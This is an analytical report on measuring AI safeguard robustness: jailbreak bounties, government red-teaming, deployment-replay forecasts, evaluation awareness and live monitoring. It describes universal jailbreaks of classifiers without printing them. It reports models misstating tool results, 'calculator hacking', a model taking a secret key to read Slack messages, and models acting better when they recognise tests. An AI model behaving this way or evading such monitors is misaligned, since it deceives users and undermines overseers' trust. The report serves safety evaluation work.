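| System | Attack queries | High-risk findings | Findings per 100,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight | Real traffic refused |
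|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4, at half detail | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1, at half detail | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None, at similar detail to an unguarded model | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None, at half detail | 0.050% |

The last figure in the bottom row comes from a shadow deployment, which the next section explains. The entry for the cascade uses a stricter standard than the other three. An attack that answered all eight questions at half detail would have counted as universal for the first two systems, but the cascade's result doesn't rule out such an attack.

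All four systems refuse a tiny share of traffic, compared with 44% for the prototype, and the production system costs about a thirtieth as much to run as the separate classifiers. These changes would be progress even if robustness had only stayed the same.

Attacks that get answers past the classifiers can also make those answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a difficult science exam with and without two of the attacks that had beaten the first system. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other. The grading compares an answer's contents with a list of expected points, so it may give credit to an answer with serious mistakes elsewhere. The researchers find the drop in accuracy only partly reassuring, because it varied so much that attackers could probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

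### Was the exchange classifier twice as robust?

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the exchange classifier had 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt than the separate classifiers. The rounded counts give a ratio of 2.1, with 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries for the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 for the exchange classifier. An improvement is plausible because the exchange classifier sees both sides of a conversation and so has more information, but counts this small are weak evidence on their own.

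Suppose both systems were equally robust. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, so each finding had a 24.5% chance of falling on it. The chance that two or fewer of the 15 findings would do so is

0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³,

which comes to about 25%. A result this favourable to the new design would therefore turn up in one of every four such comparisons between equal systems. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.5 to 19. The exchange classifier could be half as robust as the old system or many times better.

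The evidence for improvement is stronger when the three later systems are pooled. Together they had eight findings in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this favourable to the later systems would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is decent evidence that the newer designs are better as a group, though pooling them after seeing the results is likely to overstate the evidence slightly.

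Both calculations treat every query as an independent trial, although one person may send thousands of variations on a single idea. If one participant had found six of the old system's 13 faults with the same basic approach, there would be eight separate discoveries on the old system and two on the new. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least that favourable to the new one would occur more than half the time.

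The query count also depends on whether participants automate their queries. The production system received 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or almost two a minute, which suggests that some participants used programs to send them. Automation raises the number of queries, so findings per query can fall even if the classifiers haven't improved. Cunningham and colleagues also exclude anyone whose queries the classifier refused 5% of the time or less. This removes people who joined for the free model access, but it makes the count depend partly on the classifier being tested.

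Anthropic also changed the rules midway. For the cascade and the production system, it replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their grading lists, and shifted the rewards towards universal attacks. The samples should have helped attackers, which would make the later systems' low rates more impressive. But lower pay for partial successes may have discouraged people from looking for or reporting them, in which case the rates are misleadingly low.

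### Experts outside the bounty

The paper's most informative result, reported in a footnote, is that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty's participants had sent 569,000 queries to the same system without finding a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's.

The cascade thus became an accidental positive control for the bounty. Three of the four systems had universal jailbreaks, and the bounty found them in two. If the bounty misses a third of such systems, finding no universal jailbreak reduces the odds that a system has one by a factor of only about three. Three cases are also too few to estimate the miss rate reliably (the 95% interval runs from 1% to 91%).

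This affects how much we can infer from the production system's clean record. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which announced that system, emphasises that no red teamer had yet found a universal jailbreak. That claim is about a newer system than the cascade, so the footnote doesn't contradict it. But the campaign behind it had about a third as many queries as the campaign that failed to find the cascade's weaknesses, and the announcement doesn't mention the experts' success.

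A bounty tests a system only against the people who join it. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the prototype programme, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. Most participants earned little and a few earned a lot, so the work suits enthusiasts and people who can risk working for little pay. It may not interest specialists with a steady income from security work.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the continuing version of the scheme, offers free access to the latest guarded model and up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Its terms probably deter some potential participants. Applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers their findings even after Anthropic has fixed them, and Anthropic alone decides whether a jailbreak qualifies. There are good reasons to keep working attacks secret, but the terms also mean that outsiders learn the results only when Anthropic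 publishes them.

Bounties are still useful. Participants found four universal jailbreaks in the first of the four systems, and Anthropic used the findings to redesign the classifiers. A bounty also draws on a wider range of ideas than a small professional team does. But when participants find nothing, the system still needs a second test by people who would not have applied to the bounty.

### What an hour of effort measures

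Attacker hours are easier to interpret than query counts, because an attack takes time whatever tools the attacker uses. Hours still need careful interpretation, since the same campaign can produce at least three different figures for them.

Suppose ten people attack the refund shop's filter. Two succeed, after 10 hours and 30 hours, and the other eight give up after 40 hours each. The successful attackers took 20 hours on average, and the faster one took 10. But the whole group spent 360 hours for two successes, or 180 hours per success. The 20-hour average leaves out everyone who failed, so it would be the same if a hundred people had given up instead of eight.

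In Cunningham and colleagues' test of the production system, participants worked for a total of 1,736 hours and produced one high-risk finding, which took its discoverer 30 hours. That finding alone would disprove a claim that every skilled attacker needs more than 40 hours, provided that answering six or seven of the eight questions counts as success. An estimate of how often people like these participants succeed should use the total hours.

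The time to the first success also depends on how many people are trying. If each attacker succeeds at a constant rate, once every 180 hours on average, 50 people working at the same time will produce their first success in an average of 3.6 hours. The public challenge's "five days" likewise depends on the number of participants, and a larger crowd might have needed only two. The four universal jailbreaks of the separate classifiers took an average of 27 self-reported hours, and the only one for the exchange classifier took 100, but a smaller campaign could have produced a later success by chance.

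A campaign that ends with no success gives only a lower limit on the average effort per success. If successes come at a constant rate, the rule of three applies to hours as it does to trials, and the average is probably at least a third of the hours spent. With 4,720 hours spent on the prototype, a universal jailbreak would probably have taken this group at least about 1,600 hours on average, or 1,100 if the low estimate of the total is right.

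That limit assumes that every hour of participants' time is equally productive, which is false. An expert may succeed in a day where a hundred beginners never would. People also learn, so their twentieth hour is likely to be more productive than their first, and 100 people who each spend 47 hours are not equivalent to one person who spends 4,700.

Testers' access can affect the results as much as their skill does. Sharma and colleagues told participants how the prototype worked and let them revise most reports once after feedback. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it gave government testers in the United States and Britain the classifiers' scores as they worked. The testers could see how close an attempt had come, which sped up their search, and long collaboration led them to more complex weaknesses. An ordinary criminal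 has none of these advantages. Developers who want to find faults should still grant them, but should not present the hours testers spent as the time a criminal would need.

Automation makes human hours harder to compare over time. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a tool, a person can search through far more attacks in an hour than before. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, covering 7,826 harmful requests. That many attempts once required a bounty with many participants. Both models resisted most of the attacks.

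### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests safeguards with its own specialists, often before a model's release. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

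This is the clearest evidence against any claim that current safeguards make misuse impossible, but safeguards do vary in strength. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get the first system to answer requests about biological misuse, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to get answers from the second.

The comparison covers one test of each system, so the exact multiple means little. The two times also reflect different kinds of work, because the expert broke the first system with a publicly known weakness but had to invent a new attack for the second. The increase therefore reflects the combined effect of better classifiers, better training and the developer's speed in closing known weaknesses, which AISI also credits.

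The improvement was uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of AISI's red team, reports that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI explains that users of a downloaded model can remove its refusal training and switch off any separate monitor. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public contest, scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defences.

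AISI's 2026 results concern cybersecurity more than biology. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, also says jailbreaking OpenAI's newest chatbot took six hours and describes a custom program that sends thousands of prompts.

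The six hours in 2026 and the seven in 2025 come from different domains, so the drop does not necessarily mean that defenses got weaker. Because security professionals make many requests that resemble an attacker's, a cyber classifier has to let more through. AISI observes that subjects with fewer harmless uses are easier to defend.

OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the test, so the six-hour result applies to an earlier version. AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

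A developer can learn more from repeated rounds of red-teaming than from one. If the same testers, with the same access, need six hours to find a way past the defence in the first round, 20 in the second and 60 in the third, the defence is improving. If every round takes them six hours, the repairs are closing individual routes without making the next one harder to find. According to OpenAI, AISI has been testing its biological safeguards continuously since May 2025, rather than for any one launch, which would allow this kind of comparison.

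### Dollars, percentages and severity

Other testers measure effort in money, which covers both people's time and computing. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost of making four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers did not succeed with Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

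GPT-5.6 therefore passed one independent test within weeks of reports that another tester, AISI, had broken it in every round. The results are compatible because AISI attacked pre-launch versions, OpenAI then blocked the attacks it knew about, and a government team may well be able to find attacks that testers on a limited budget cannot.

OpenAI also publishes success rates on its own collection of attacks. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the model's safety overview, OpenAI also retests jailbreaks from earlier periods and runs new automated attacks. Retesting is a sensible way to check that old weaknesses haven't returned, but a higher refusal rate on such a set doesn't show how many hours a new attack would take. For new attacks, OpenAI relies on outside testers and bounties, including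 a public bounty for universal jailbreaks that F41LUR3-F1R57's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) noted in April.

All of these measures require agreement on what counts as a break, which can be contentious. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic concluded from internal tests, outside testers and a bounty that breaking the model's cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have broken them. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A bounty avoids some of these disputes because it fixes the questions and the threshold in advance, which a public claim does not.

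In response to the lack of a common standard, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. It adds up scores for four properties:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

A jailbreak that scores zero on the first property gets a zero overall. Reviewers may raise the final level but not lower it.

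The last two properties separate the effort of using an attack from the effort of discovering it, which a single count of hours combines. If a specialist took months to find a jailbreak and only a trusted reporter knows about it, it scores zero for how easily others could obtain it. If it becomes public, it gets the full score on that property, even though the attack and the safeguard are the same.

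The first property can move in the opposite direction. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw was new, but the same output would score zero today because every security scanner detects it. Developers who keep a list of old findings have to rescore them as attackers' other tools improve. A finding that was severe when a red team reported it may no longer matter by the time someone cites it as evidence.

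## Replaying real traffic before release

A red team chooses its own attacks, so its results don't measure how often a system will go wrong in ordinary use. The refund shop needs to know how often that will happen when it considers moving its agent to a newer model. Its archive holds a year of customers' mail, which is a better guide to next month's mail than anything a tester would make up. The shop can test with real mail in two ways without changing what any customer receives.

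A shop can test a new model before release by replaying old correspondence. The model writes the next reply to each old thread, and staff check the replies instead of sending them. A new filter is better suited to shadow deployment, in which the shop runs it on each day's mail and records what it would have blocked, while the old filter still makes the decisions.

### Hard prompts and ordinary use

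Developers already test new models on real conversations, but they tend to pick difficult ones. OpenAI's system cards report scores on "challenging prompts", which come from conversations in which earlier models behaved badly. Failures on these prompts are common enough to count, but far more common than in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) reports failure rates in both settings for several OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 produced hateful content on 15.9% of the challenging prompts for that category and in 0.038% of its replies in ordinary use, about 400 times less often.

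That ratio changes from model to model, so a developer can't estimate the failure rate in real use by dividing the rate on hard prompts by 400. For help with non-violent crime, the failure rate on hard prompts fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.2 to zero with GPT-5.4, but the rate in real use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies. For extremist content, neither model failed on the hard prompts, but the rate in real use rose more than fivefold.

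### Replay in five steps

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. **Sample.** They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, which gives them a "prefix", and delete everything after it.
2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in software that resembles the real product.
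3. **Audit.** An automated search looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Freeze and forecast.** For each kind of misbehaviour, they fix the instructions of a grader, a language model that marks replies. The share of replies it marks becomes the forecast for the new model.
5. **Check.** After the release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

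Freezing the graders matters because a stricter grader in the last step could make an accurate forecast look too low. But even with frozen graders, a successful check doesn't show that the measured rates are correct. If a grader misses half of all lies, it will probably do so in both the simulation and real use, and the forecast will look accurate even though both measured rates are about half the true rate.

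### How good the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Software first removed account identifiers and other identifying details, and the researchers published only aggregate rates. They tracked 20 categories, 11 for disallowed content such as harassment and 9 for faults such as inventing the result of a search.

Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were made without knowledge of the results. The researchers registered a set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then improved their software and registered a final set on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. For earlier models, the researchers applied the method retrospectively.

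These seven categories show the range of results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
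| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a calculation while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this fault was 21 times too low. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a median error across all the forecasts of a factor of 1.5.

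The simulation did best at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts did in seven (54%). The two methods gave different results in five cases, and the simulation was right each time. Three of those cases involved extremist content, for which the hard prompts never produced a failure and so could not show a change. This is a real weakness of hard prompts, but the 38-point gap comes largely from that one category.

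Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with the assumption that nothing would change, so that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast p by

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

where K is the number of faults found in N real replies. A lower score means that the forecast made the actual count less surprising. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so it had no overall advantage over last release's rates.

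Common faults dominate this average. The simulation's largest gain, on tool results, almost exactly cancelled its largest loss, on fabricated facts. A copying error also changed the outcome. The researchers first recorded GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which put the simulation slightly ahead. They published both versions.

In eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's rate was closer to the actual rate than the last release's was. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the simpler method of forecasting no change, which is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in these categories, and nobody knows before the release which categories they will be. But a developer who forecasts no change gets no warning of new problems. With the simulation, OpenAI would have had warning that false claims about tools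 were about to triple. The simulation would also have wrongly suggested that calculator hacking was nearly gone, when it was about to triple.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users write different things to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the model's real deployment conditions. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on prefixes from its own post-release conversations.

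Suppose the refund shop does the same. The new model makes 2 bad refunds per 10,000 letters when replayed on last year's mail, 3 when replayed on the mail it received after release, and 12 in actual use. The two replays used the same model and software, so the change in mail accounts for a factor of 1.5. The second replay and actual use had the same model and mail, so the remaining factor of 4 must come from differences in the software. Together they make the forecast 6 times too low. The two errors can also go in opposite directions and partly cancel, so a forecast can be accurate even when both are large.

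For GPT-5.4, the worst errors came mostly from the software. If the simulation had reproduced the real conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's, and they have since changed this. A software cause is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will write. Only later forecasts will show whether the fix works.

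Recent conversations may also make better prefixes than old ones. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during that time.

### Finding faults nobody listed

The researchers know of only one new kind of misbehaviour in this traffic, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. They report that their audit of a simulated release would have found it before the real release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common fault that they already knew about when they ran the audit.

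The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. With about 700,000 conversations, the rule of three would put the upper limit for an unseen fault at about 1 in 233,000. Williams and colleagues claim only 1 in 35,000 because they assume the audit needs at least ten examples in the sample to detect a fault. A fault that common would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten such faults, which brings the total chance of missing one to 5%. The calculation is sound, but nobody has tested whether ten examples are always enough. Planting ten examples of an invented fault and checking whether the audit finds them would serve as a positive control.

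### Whether the model can tell

Replay also deals with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This problem affects most safety tests and may change the model's behaviour. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment. According to its system card, quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation". Anthropic withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on one set of extreme scenarios because the model had so often recognised them as tests.

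One of the three ways Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 was to show transcripts to a separate copy of the model and ask whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, along with 5.1% of simulated ones and 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests. Its reasoning suggests that it mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from users who were trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

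The other two measures used the model's reasoning. Mentions of being in an alignment test appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of conventional alignment tests. Reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of those tests. On all three measures, the rates in simulated and real conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of each other.

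These measures differ because a model may recognize a test only when asked, or notice one without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six models did not voice awareness of being tested in more than 93.9% of samples, although the researchers could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the models' internal activity. Counting only voiced awareness may therefore underestimate how often models notice tests, but the internal difference might reflect only the subject or style of the prompts.

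The choice of material can distort the question-based measure too. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), 98 of the 413 test transcripts show agents at work, compared with 145 of the 333 real ones. A detector that labelled every agent transcript real and every chat a test would be right 62% of the time without recognising anything about testing. The benchmark therefore separates agent transcripts from chats. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) also puts tasks from the institute's own coding work into their original setting, so that researchers can see whether the task or the setting reveals that it is a test.

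Other developers have begun to make similar comparisons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that its model mentioned being tested about as often in most safety tests as in real use. Jailbreak tests were the exception, because the model sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak. The developers think these remarks may help the model resist, and a real attacker would presumably prompt them too.

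### Agents and their tools

Replay is harder for an agent than for a chatbot. If a shop replays an old complaint, the new model may call the refund tool, and the shop can't let it pay a real customer a second time. The shop can't remove the tool either, because the agent's next step depends on what the tool returns. The order database has also changed since the original complaint.

Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' answers in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The simulating model could see what happened in the original session, run commands in a copy of the code from that date, look up past answers to similar calls, and read from network services without changing anything. To test realism, they showed a judge a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. When the simulating model had none of these aids, the judge mistook the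 simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When it had all of them, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a newer use of the method. Before releasing Astra in September, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor graded the severity of each result from 0 to 4, where 3 meant that a reasonable user would strongly object to what the model did. In one level 3 case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

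| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at severity 3 | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks in which the model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Severe flags fell by 53%, a drop that chance alone is unlikely to explain. If the two counts are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. However, flags for searching for credentials became more common.

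The last row shows that Astra's rate of evaluation awareness was more than 12 times higher than the 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Replay therefore did not hide the test from Astra as well as it had from GPT-5.2. OpenAI gives more weight to a comparison in which the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time. That is fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the judge could still find some difference. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, so stated awareness is unlikely to explain the improvement.

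Models voiced awareness of being tested much more often in conventional tests than in replayed traffic. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such statements in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

The monitor relied on the model's written reasoning to judge misalignment, and the same system card says that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Some of the fall in flags could therefore reflect less evidence in the reasoning rather than less misalignment. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about use inside the company, where the tasks came from, and not as a direct measure of safety for outside users.

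### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's traffic, but they can replay public conversations. WildChat is a collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting their chats be published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three models and compared the rate of each fault with the real rate in production. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

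Forecasts from replayed conversations are useful for roughly ranking faults from rare to common, but much less useful for a decision about a single fault. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the six categories most closely related to agents' work, such as false claims about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Much of this is due to the conversations used, since about two thirds have no more than two messages from the user and 3% are a single greeting.

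Outsiders also can't see the models' private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read when they judge misalignment. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error in the misalignment categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This makes sense, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 of the conversations to compare 15 models from four companies, something no company could do with private traffic. Their ranking was almost identical to an earlier one based on Anthropic's automated tests, for the 11 models that appeared in both. The judge was an OpenAI model, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have been biased towards OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model, so its agreement doesn't rule out that bias.

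### What old conversations leave out

The ChatGPT study excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who doesn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also excluded API traffic. A company like the refund shop would normally connect an agent through the API, so the forecasts don't cover the shop's use. People with something to hide may also be more likely to use temporary chats or withhold their data.

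Users don't react in a replay, either. If the new model asks a customer for a photograph of the broken coffee machine, the test ends there, and the shop can't see how the customer would have answered or what the agent would have done next. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments. That result may hold for faults that show up in a single reply, but it is less reassuring for harm that builds up over a long conversation. People may also use a new model for things the old one couldn't do, and old conversations won't contain those requests.

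Replaying traffic usually misses rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it.

Determined attackers are rare in ordinary traffic, and replay is a weak test even of their attacks. They wrote their prompts for the old model, perhaps rewording them after each refusal. In replay, the new model receives the same prompts, and nobody rewords them if it refuses. Safeguards that stop fixed attacks like these often fail against adaptive ones. OpenAI describes replay as an addition to red teaming, not a replacement for it.

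### Shadow deployment of a filter

Shadow deployment avoids two of these problems, because the conversations are current and the replies are the ones users receive. Cunningham and colleagues used it to test the newest version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which filter weapons-related requests. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the classifiers examined real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. They flagged 0.05% of all queries for refusal. The 2025 version had raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

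The test also measured how much computation the system used. Of every million queries, the lightweight first stage passed about 55,000 (5.5%) to the more compute-intensive second stage, and about 500 would have been refused.

Testing on public conversations would have given a less accurate estimate of the refusal rate. For two earlier versions, the researchers had set the threshold so that the classifiers refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but both refused a smaller share of real traffic.

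The flag rate is evidence for a usability claim because, even if every flag was a mistake, the filter would have wrongly refused only one query in 2,000. But those refusals could be concentrated among a few people. If 1% of queries came from chemists and biologists and all the flags were on their queries, one in 20 of their queries would be refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that the first-stage detector, tested by itself, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than another classifier did. The rate could also differ in live use, because people who are refused may rephrase the question and trigger the filter again.

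The flag rate contains almost no information about missed attacks. Suppose ten queries in a million come from people seeking help with a weapon, and the filter also flags 490 harmless ones. It flags 500 queries (0.050%) if it catches all ten attacks and 490 (0.049%) if it misses them all. Both round to the published figure, and a filter that was switched off would have a flag rate of zero, the best possible. The evidence that these classifiers stop attacks comes from the red-team campaigns, in which the testers knew which queries were attacks.

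## Monitoring the live system

Releasing a system exposes it to real attackers and gives the developer time to look for them, though release alone doesn't show how many attacks the system's filter misses. Staff can read flagged exchanges, search old logs with better tools, and hear from outsiders about harm that got through.

### From the log to the repair

A monitoring pipeline has five stages: collection, flagging, review, action and feedback. In the refund shop, the software records every email, tool call and payment. Overnight, a program scores the day's records and flags the suspicious ones. A staff member reads those and decides which are attacks. The shop then blocks the senders and tries to recover the money, and an engineer adds the new trick to the filter's training data.

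Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a pipeline like this for weapons-related requests. The Constitutional Classifiers check each exchange as it happens, and more powerful classifiers check traffic later, when no user is waiting for an answer. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for working jailbreaks and leaked access keys. Adjusting the classifiers in response to a jailbreak often takes one to ten days, but a fault that needs a new kind of defence can take months to fix.

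Anthropic tested the feedback stage on about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-team campaign, split by date into two halves. A language model wrote variations on the first half's attacks, and Anthropic trained a classifier on those variations. The attack success rate on the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, though putting it into service could take days. The share of questions wrongly blocked in a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

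Splitting the attacks by date is a sensible way to imitate real use, because engineers have to stop new attacks using what they know about earlier ones. But both halves came from the same campaign, and its participants probably kept working on the same ideas, so the improvement may be smaller against new attackers.

Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10–20% of days. A developer can test this expectation by recording when each such jailbreak appeared and when the fix took effect. The first date is hard to establish because the developer may know only when someone reported the jailbreak, not when attackers began using it.

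### Traffic the monitor never sees

A monitor can flag only what somebody has logged and may lawfully read. If people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer gets no logs. Some business customers have privacy agreements that limit what the provider can share or examine. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gathers obstacles like these from three workshops and 87 papers for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers, hosting companies and service providers each hold only part of the information, and an employer can't see what staff do with AI on their personal accounts.

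Retention limits create another gap. If the shop deletes its mail after 30 days and buys a better filter two months after an attack, the new filter can't check the messages from that attack. Keeping mail longer would help, but it would also expose more customers if somebody stole the archive.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different points in an operation, so each provider may see only a fragment that looks harmless.

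These gaps matter more if attackers concentrate in them. If the monitor doesn't cover 5% of traffic and attackers are no more common there than elsewhere, it can catch at most 95% of attacks. If half the attackers have moved to the uncovered traffic, it can catch at most half.

### Ninety true alarms and 5,000 false ones

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. Staff receive 90 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 50 is real. The same monitor would look excellent on traffic with more harm in it:

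| Harmful exchanges in 10 million | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 4,950 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 5,000 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

Because of this base-rate problem, staff who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 424 hours to find the 90 real cases. They may also stop reading carefully, as the testers of Anthropic's coding agent seem to have done after approving dozens of harmless requests. For half the alarms to be true, the false-flag rate would have to fall from 0.05% to about 0.0009%.

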